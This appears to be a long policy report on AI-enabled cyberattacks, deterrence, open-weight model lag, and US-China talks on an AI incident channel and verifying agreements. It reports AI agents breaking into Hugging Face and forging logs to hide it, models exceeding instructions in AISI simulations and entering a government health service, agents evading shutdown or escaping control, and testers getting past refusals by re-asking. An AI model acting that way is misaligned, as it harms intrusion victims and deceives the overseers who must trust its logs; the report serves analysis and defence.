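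In this example with invented numbers, a foreign government is considering whether to lock a hospital's records during a dispute. It values success at 200 points and has a 30% chance of succeeding, so its expected gain is 60 points. Preparing the attack would subtract 20 points, and a 25% chance of a 200-point penalty would subtract another 50 on average. The total expected loss of 70 points is greater than the expected gain, so the government leaves the hospital alone.

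Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Situation | Expected gain | Cost | Expected penalty | Attacker's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| AI cuts the cost to 5 | 60 | 5 | 50 | +5 |
| Weaker attribution cuts the chance of punishment to 10% | 60 | 5 | 20 | +35 |
| Better defence cuts the chance of success to 10% | 20 | 5 | 20 | −5 |

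AI would probably also raise the chance of success, which the example leaves out to keep the changes separate.

The victim could threaten a heavier penalty instead of improving its defences. But once the attack costs 5 points and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 550 points, nearly three times the original. The attacker might not believe that anyone would impose such a penalty over one hospital, whereas better defences work whether or not the attacker believes a threat.

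### Constant contact

The United States decided in 2018 that threats were not enough to deter cyberattacks. The Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy had sought to "mitigate risk" and "control escalation", but its 2018 strategy accepted more risk, according to War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward*. US Cyber Command's *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, also from 2018, sets out the doctrine behind the change, "persistent engagement". Under it, American operators stay in constant contact with adversaries on the networks those adversaries use, and disrupt their operations as close to the source as possible. In *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* (2019), General Paul Nakasone, then the command's head, argued that his forces "cannot operate episodically".

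Suppose Cyber Command learned that a foreign agency was preparing to attack hospitals. It could disable the agency's servers, or give security companies copies of the agency's tools so they could block them. Both steps make the attack more expensive and less likely to succeed before it begins, even if the attacker doubts that the United States would retaliate. Nye thinks the doctrine also strengthens deterrence, because an adversary that keeps losing its tools has to keep paying for new ones.

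The drawback of persistent engagement is constant contact between rivals. The Cipher Brief's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* points out that this differs from an arms race because both sides are using their weapons. Persistent engagement also conflicts with requests for restraint, because a rival that discovers intruders in its networks may assume they are preparing an attack.

AI also creates a practical problem, because Cyber Command could not follow everyone who downloads a model, even if it used AI to follow more adversaries at once. Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, reports that the military designed the doctrine for a small number of sophisticated adversaries. Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, who once led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, told a conference in April that the doctrine was now "insufficient by itself", although she still wanted the United States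 to keep "sparring" far from its own territory.

### What AI changes between states

Threats of punishment seem to work best against the most destructive attacks. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told reporters at the same conference that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from causing blackouts. The record so far is consistent with this. States spy on one another constantly, but they seldom shut down critical services outside war or near-war. The intruders who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 chose a country with much less power to retaliate than the United States. But nobody can count the attacks that American threats have prevented, because a government that dropped a planned attack looks the same as one that never planned any.

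AI could weaken these threats by making attacks faster. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest range, whereas seven governments took eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. A late penalty can still deter if the attacker expects it. Speed matters more while an attack is under way. If officials have only minutes to respond, they may let software retaliate automatically, and retaliation against the wrong country could start a second conflict.

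AI also lets a state do more with fewer people. A government with a handful of skilled hackers could run hundreds of intrusions, each too small to justify sanctions even if the total damage was large. Prosecutors would have fewer people to charge, too. In 2014 American prosecutors named five Chinese officers, but in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people reportedly made only a few important decisions in each intrusion.

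The victim may also be unsure whether any government ordered the attack. If a model used by a Chinese agency shut down a hospital in Ohio, the agency might have ordered it, or the model might have gone beyond its instructions, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in AISI's simulations. A criminal could also have been running the same model. Investigators identify groups partly by their tools and working habits, and these clues are less useful when spies and criminals use the same free software. This uncertainty would give a guilty government a new excuse and make it harder for an innocent one to prove that it wasn't involved.

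Victims could hold each government responsible for any system it runs, whatever the system's instructions were. Governments would then gain much less from claiming that a system acted outside its instructions, and they would have a reason to supervise their models. But victims would also end up punishing some governments for accidents, and the UN's 2015 norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage.

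Governments that fear escalation will probably still avoid the most dangerous targets, and cyber operations have rarely led to physical fighting. The risk of escalation grows if cheap, capable models lead governments to carry out more operations against each other's military networks. Some of these networks may share equipment with the systems that control nuclear weapons. A model that disrupted such a system by mistake could make a government think an adversary was trying to disarm it, and leave it little time to check whether that was true.

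### Agents that act alone

Some researchers expect "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. Besides breaking in, such an agent would have to keep its own computers running, coordinate its copies and evade anyone trying to shut it down. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every seven or eight months, as it had up to 2025, these agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. AISI has since found faster progress, so they could arrive earlier. But no published government test has shown a model hiding from alert defenders for weeks.

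Autonomy would help a state avoid blame, because investigators get another chance to trace an operator each time one logs in to steer or repair an agent. A government that fears punishment therefore has a reason to let its agents run without intervention for longer, which makes accidents more likely. Better attribution is still worth having, but it could encourage some governments to take that risk.

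Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that armed forces will want AI cyber agents. They expect states to use them to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the threat of mass disruption gives a state power over its rivals. They also expect some states to build a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from its networks. Such a system would appeal especially to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

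A dead hand would be a poor deterrent, even though it is meant to make punishment certain. A rival has to know about a threat to fear it, but a government that revealed which power stations its agent could reach would show the rival what to repair. If the government kept the details secret, the rival might not believe the threat. The agent would also have to decide by itself who had attacked, perhaps during a war and with damaged communications, and human investigators get this wrong even with much more time.

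Dubber and Lazar worry most that operators might lose control of an agent that had spread copies of itself across the internet. Defenders could never be certain that they had removed every copy. Threats would be useless against such an agent because nobody who could be punished would be able to call it off. Dubber and Lazar recommend separating critical networks from one another and keeping manual controls and paper records as a fallback. A hospital that can treat patients from paper charts for a week has some protection against an agent nobody controls, as well as against ordinary failures such as a burst pipe in the server room.

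Matt Tait, a former security specialist at GCHQ, wrote in September that there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running elsewhere, because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers", which are found almost only in data centres. Dubber and Lazar accept that running a model in pieces on scattered machines would be slow and unreliable, but think this is an engineering problem that well-resourced states could solve within a few years. They note that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without anyone noticing in time. They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, programs of a few hundred kilobytes that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017.

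Those two programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they spread so easily only because they were small, and no program that small can plan like a frontier model. Tait's argument is convincing for today's largest models but less so for smaller ones, and it doesn't apply to an agent that a state runs from its own data centre. For the next few years, a state's agent making a mistake while unsupervised seems a more likely danger than one that keeps running on the internet indefinitely.

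### What ordinary security still stops

Many security professionals think this discussion is exaggerated. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects several of their arguments, including Tait's, made after AI models reached real systems during tests over the summer. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took those incidents seriously, but complained that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, listed familiar remedies, such as restricting what AI agents may do and watching for unusual behaviour.

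Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the agents would get in, stay there or escape the police.

The NCSC's account of real attacks partly supports the sceptics. In November it found that attackers using AI had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their agents' tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A hospital that installs security updates promptly and requires more than a password to log in would therefore have stopped many, if not most, of these attacks.

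A hospital may know how to protect itself and still not do it. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, Martin reported. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a server, the attacker can move on to the next target, but a hospital whose agent does the same may have to cancel operations. The hospital therefore has to test its agent first and keep someone watching it. General Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA and Cyber Command, expected organisations with little money to suffer most and thought they would need federal help.

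The sceptics also base their case on past attacks, most of which probably did not involve the strongest models. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy, which had no active defenders, suggests that well-configured software will protect a hospital less once criminals have models this capable, though it doesn't refute the sceptics. Hospitals would then depend more on people who watch the network, the part of security they can least afford.

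### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, officials warned of a wave of attacks they had not yet observed. Software makers released fixes at record rates after the Five Eyes warning in June, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported much the same in early November. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The delay is unsurprising because victims can take weeks to discover and report an intrusion.

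The attackers combined automated hacking tools with open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. A reseller buys access and passes it on, so the model's developer sees the reseller's account but not the person behind the requests. The hacking tools were originally meant for security testers. One appeared in July, and attackers were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The tool's page on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline on 8 October, but a search covering June to late November found 8,427 copies visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the page went offline. Researchers and legitimate testers ran some of these copies, so the figure is not a count of attackers, but it shows that withdrawing a tool achieves little once people have the files.

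On 5 December the FBI issued its own public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The attackers had automated much of the work, from studying their targets to stealing data. ThreatRoundup reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The campaigns therefore did not involve the autonomous agents that worry Dubber and Lazar. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

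None of these agencies published attack counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because officials and companies were looking for AI tools more carefully than before. But the British and American agencies described similar attacks in the same months, which makes a real increase likely.

The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests. Investigators may know more than they have said, and cases often take years. So far, though, anyone considering a similar attack has seen little sign of punishment. Criminals are also harder to punish if they live in a country that won't extradite them. Mandia expected criminal groups, particularly in Russia, to get hold of open models or use stolen logins for closed ones, and to train models to carry out attacks cheaply.

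In the invented example, an attacker who faces no penalty still gains 15 points from the 5-point attack after better defences have cut the chance of success to 10%. Defences alone would have to cut that chance below 2.5% to make the attack unprofitable, which is a high standard for one hospital. A fairly well-defended hospital may be safe without meeting it, because criminals usually don't need to attack any particular hospital and others are easier. But it loses this protection when AI lets criminals try every hospital with little effort.

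### The months before anyone can download it

Slower release is meant to keep the strongest models away from such people while defenders prepare. Its value depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. Most of AISI's internal measurements in 2025 had put it at six to ten months.

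AISI found the most recent closed models whose scores an open model could match, then compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. A gap of four to seven months is therefore a better estimate for the summer's best open model than for open models in general. AISI gave less weight to the ranges because it had fewer of them, and thought its setup slightly understated the open models' abilities.

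AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the closed models to repair flaws before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests of open models. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to run than the closed ones they matched.

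There may be little time before open models catch up with the leading models. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months ended between August and early November 2026 if counted from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, and ends between January and April 2027 if counted from OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra. These dates are rough, as AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted.

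Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, then tried to slow the spread of hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported the company's announcement that it had made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less capable of cyberattacks. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. The company also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

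| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model failed about twice as many tasks as the uncut one, but the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, which improved it in every field the company worked on. Most of the hacking ability probably came from general skill at programming and long tasks, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Anyone with enough computing power can also train the downloaded model on the missing material.

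DeepSeek's competing open model scored higher than the version Moonshot released, so Moonshot's restraint could do little to limit the hacking ability available to attackers. It would achieve more if other developers did the same. Still, Moonshot, a Chinese company, published a comparison showing that it had made its own product worse at hacking, without an agreement between governments.

### Which attackers each approach can affect

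Threatening punishment is most useful against a government that has a lot to lose and is considering an attack it could not hide. China fits this better than North Korea. Russia is harder to deter because it is already under heavy sanctions and has less to lose from new ones. Threats do little to deter espionage, which most governments expect and practise themselves. They deter criminals only if the police can reach them or another government can persuade the country hosting them to act.

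Better defence affects every kind of attacker, but Nye expects it to matter more against criminals and other private groups than against major states, because a large intelligence agency with enough time can get past most defences. AI might narrow this gap by giving criminals some of the same patience and skill. Defence is also the only one of the three that would help against an AI agent whose operators had lost control of it.

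Releasing models more slowly has little effect on a state that can train its own strong models or steal someone else's. It mainly affects people who depend on models that others have built, and some of them still get access through resellers. AISI estimates that it delays the rest by less than a year.

The hardest person to deter is therefore a criminal in a country that protects him, using a downloaded model against a hospital that hasn't fixed known flaws in its software. Threats don't deter him, and he already has the model. The attacks that the NCSC and the FBI described in the autumn, which used free models and old flaws, look more like his than like a cyberwar between governments.

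## 2025 and 2026: talks on limits at the UN and between Washington and Beijing

When a criminal abroad attacks a hospital, the hospital's government has to ask another government to arrest him. Since 2025, governments have discussed AI-enabled attacks at the UN, where every member state can take part and any of them can hold up a decision. The United States and China have also discussed them directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December, neither set of talks had led to a published limit on models' hacking ability.

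### The UN's permanent forum

A UN working group open to all members discussed cyber security from 2021 to July 2025. Although Russia invaded Ukraine during the talks, every member accepted the final report, and the group agreed on a permanent successor called the Global Mechanism. Earlier UN groups on the subject had all been temporary, so members had to renegotiate each time whether and how to continue, which left them with two rival processes in 2018. The new body meets every year and decides by consensus. It has two smaller groups, one for particular security problems and one for helping countries build their defences.

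According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the working group's final report notes that AI models have made malicious cyber activity easier, for example by generating malware. Members also agreed that AI systems and their training data should be safe and secure. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority. The United States and Israel opposed going into detail because they considered the subject outside the mandate of both the working group and its successor. This procedural objection would keep detailed talks about the strongest models out of the forum where most countries can take part.

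The existing norms may already cover much of the problem. The article on the UN's role argues that states can apply them to AI without renegotiation because they deal with behaviour and intent. But this works only when somebody intended the attack. The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage, and the one on territory applies only to operations that a state knowingly allows. If a company's AI agents broke into a foreign hospital before its staff noticed, the company's home government would have broken neither norm.

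The UN announced two further bodies in September 2025: a scientific panel that will report each year on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are consultative and can't enforce anything. The Security Council has more power, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. According to the article, all these efforts are likely to have little effect because the main AI cyber powers are unlikely to let anyone constrain their capabilities.

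### An agreement in Beijing to talk

The Biden administration had held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. They announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

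Concern about AI had been growing in both countries since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In July Reuters reported that the talks would be held in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington wanted the talks because it was losing its lead. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, and the commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced.

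### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many of the world's open-weight models. The agents tried to hide what they had done by forging activity logs. OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers disclosed this in late August, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters took the case as a warning that groups of agents could act together for months without anyone noticing.

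In another such case, in the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

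The victims in these cases were in the United States or allied countries, which had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the agents had instead entered a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have found an American model, perhaps running on American computers, and altered logs. They might also have remembered reports that the NSA was trying out Mythos on Chinese networks. They could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the United States had attacked the hospital. American investigators could make the same mistake about a Chinese model.

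Neither government benefits from taking the blame for an accident or from retaliating over one, so both can want a warning system even if they distrust each other and intend to keep all their cyber capabilities. A warning system also needs no inspectors, so it avoids the problem that has held back limits on exploits.

### The September agenda

The American plans for the talks at first went beyond a warning system. According to Reuters' anonymous sources, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. One source said Washington worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. A White House official said no AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

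The proposal for companies has some merit because a developer that runs its own model can see suspicious requests before any government does. If Anthropic blocks a group of hackers, they can move to a Chinese company's service, and a warning might help that company recognise them. But the warning could also tell a competitor, and perhaps its government, what the hackers had tried and which safeguards had failed. American companies would be reluctant to send such warnings to Moonshot, which the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build Kimi K3. Companies also cannot police the use of open-weight models they have already released.

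The talks took place in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and they also had tariffs to discuss. China's commerce ministry described the AI session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

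On the Sunday evening, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that he wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent with each other. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Under Bessent's proposal, the two governments would only have to notify each other after an incident, whereas monitoring attacks together would have required them to share some of what they knew about hackers, perhaps including those who worked for them.

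### Two versions of the summit text

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. The passages on AI match almost word for word, so the two sides had probably negotiated them. The table compares the American wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the Chinese wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

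| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

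The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its English text. This probably makes no practical difference, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Still, the two governments published different accounts of at least one thing they had supposedly agreed on.

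Both texts omit most of the reported American agenda, including cyberattacks, distillation, and monitoring or self-policing by companies. They set no limits on building, releasing or using a model, and they do not protect any target. The incident channel is the closest they come to a limit.

AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The list then mentions a separate plan for the two countries' armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a US Cyber Command operation went wrong in a Chinese military network, the military channel might be more useful than one for AI incidents.

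The Associated Press reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. On 28 September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

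### What would happen after an alert

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. They were also setting up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. China's published summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither testing nor human control.

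EconoTimes noted that a week later the governments had not said publicly what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1971 and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials on both sides knew roughly which incidents to report, but AI incidents are harder to define. If an American company's agent read a Shanghai clinic's appointment list and changed nothing, the United States might not consider that serious, while China might suspect the agent was preparing something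 worse. A low threshold for notification could also produce more alerts than officials could investigate, if models overstep as readily in real use as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations.

Timing would affect whether the other side believed a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese investigators expect to learn of an intrusion at the Shanghai hospital and would put the chance that Washington ordered it at 60%. A government responsible for an accident would call before the victim noticed half the time. It would stay silent in other cases, often because it did not know either. A government running a deliberate operation would call early only 5% of the time, since a call would expose the operation. After an early call, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate would be

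(0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 13%

A call that came after the hospital had found the intruder would be much weaker evidence of an accident. If 90% of innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones would say at this stage that it was an accident, the call would lower the chance that the attack was deliberate only from 60% to 57%.

Once a channel exists, the victim would also draw conclusions from silence. With these numbers, the lack of an early call would raise the victim's estimate of the chance that an intrusion was deliberate from 60% to 74%. Yet the other government may have stayed silent only because the company had not noticed its agents' behaviour or had not reported it. The channel would therefore work best if developers had to tell their own governments quickly about any escape. Without that requirement, it could make some accidents look more suspicious than they do now.

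Both governments would also need someone to answer when the other called. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials, and their ministries are not obvious places to find someone who can explain, at any hour, what an AI agent is doing in a hospital. But the Treasury helps run the classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, so Bessent's department is closer to the subject than it seems.

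### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's November round. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted that meeting as the promised round.

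At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

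The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may refer to the same thing. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

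If both governments consider themselves bound by the rule Bessent described, it is the first limit on use to come out of the talks. But a cabinet secretary's remark on television is a much weaker basis than the September text, which both governments published. Xi's appeal for human control is consistent with the rule Bessent described but doesn't confirm that Xi accepted it.

The rule would also leave most AI-enabled cyber operations unrestricted. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China, people made several important decisions in each intrusion, so the hackers could have complied with the rule even though the model did nearly everything else. China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency and might not consider its decisions military at all. The United States would give up little, because Cyber Command already promises human oversight of its tools. The rule would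 matter most for automatic retaliation by a "cyber dead hand". Banning that would be useful, but it would not protect a hospital from espionage or from an attack that a general had approved.

### Whether to talk to Beijing

Former American officials have defended the talks as serving the national interest. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called the talks a matter of "self-preservation". Chu said that talking shows Americans where Chinese AI is heading and what has worked or failed. She added that without contact the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

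Her argument should appeal to sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. If American negotiators join the talks to find weaknesses, a Chinese expert who describes how an AI agent escaped from a test is helping a rival. Arms inspections raise a more serious version of this problem, because inspectors may learn too much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that the two countries could start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder this. The countries might, for example, compare ways of keeping a model inside a test network without saying which models had escaped.

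Others value the contact itself. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the leaders had finished their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. They want the two governments to be used to talking before a crisis comes. This makes sense, because officials who have handled a few minor incidents together would know whom to call and what to ask about a serious one. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management at the September summit could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

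The critics doubt that Beijing would keep its promises. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours controls on AI partly because it "intends to cheat". They say that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies broke it. They also argue that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader.

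The paper's third argument concerns verification. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, so inspecting what its owner possesses would not reveal how it is used. (According to the paper, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.) The paper concludes that the United States should instead deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to American models.

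Their evidence that China would cheat comes mainly from its record on trade agreements, along with German and Soviet violations of arms agreements. China's 2015 promise on commercial espionage gives them some support, since American officials later accused it of breaking the promise, but intrusions into American companies had also fallen sharply. The verification argument is stronger, and it applies to American promises too. American inspectors could not tell what the Ministry of State Security was doing with Kimi, and Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with the NSA's use of Mythos.

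These are objections to arms control, but the two governments have so far agreed mainly to talk and to set up a channel. The September text never included slowing American companies down, and in Shenzhen Trump himself opposed new rules. Denying China chips would also not protect a hospital in Ohio if a Chinese company lost control of its agents. The critics' concern about unequal gains applies most to the part of Bessent's plan in which the two sides would compare methods of testing models, because the side with weaker models or tests may learn more. American officials could limit that risk by sharing the kind of methods that AISI and CAISI already publish.

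China could still abuse the channel by keeping quiet about an accident, describing a deliberate attack as an accident, or sending false alarms to see how American officials responded. The first two were possible before the channel existed, and American officials would still check any warning against their own evidence. False alarms sent through the channel would be new, and they would be easier to detect if the two governments agreed on what evidence should accompany an alert.

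## What an agreement could limit, and how compliance could be checked

The United States and China gave up very little by agreeing to a channel for AI incidents. They would give up more by accepting limits on training, ability, release or targets, and each would want to check that the other was complying. Inspectors would have to enter data centres to check some of these limits, while breaches of others would be reported in the news.

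### Limits on training

Developers train a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for months. The result is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with training because it needs so much equipment.

Daley examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would let a joint office monitor it. Each country would know about the other's large training runs, but the agreement would not cap either country's abilities. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that they could not alter without being detected. The joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and request access if the two didn't match.

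To check compliance, the office might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival with the same information could work out how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency and which sites do secret government work. Even monthly totals could show how often a company starts a new experiment. A government could also store the totals until a better AI model could extract more from them.

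A state could cheat by building a hidden data centre or by splitting a run among companies in several countries. It could also obey the rule and still defeat its purpose, because better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same computation. The advantage of limiting training is that inspectors have months to catch a large run before the model exists. Daley notes that if they catch it only after someone has trained and copied the model, they gain information, but too late for it to serve as a warning.

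The threshold is a crude limit on hacking because it is based on computation. The same limit applies to a model for reading X-rays and a model for breaking into hospital computers.

### How inspectors could account for the chips

The most detailed scheme comes from a team led by RAND. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each country would declare what its large data centres had done. Inspectors would then have to establish that the data centres did the declared work, that the rules allowed this work, that the same data centres did nothing else on the side, and that the country had not left any out. A cheat would choose whichever of these four checks was weakest, so the chance of catching one is roughly

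P(caught) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

where each p is the chance that one check would expose the cheating. If three checks were 90% reliable but inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole scheme would be about 20% reliable.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. In the three technical layers, chips could keep signed records of their own work, devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declaration, and sensors could measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

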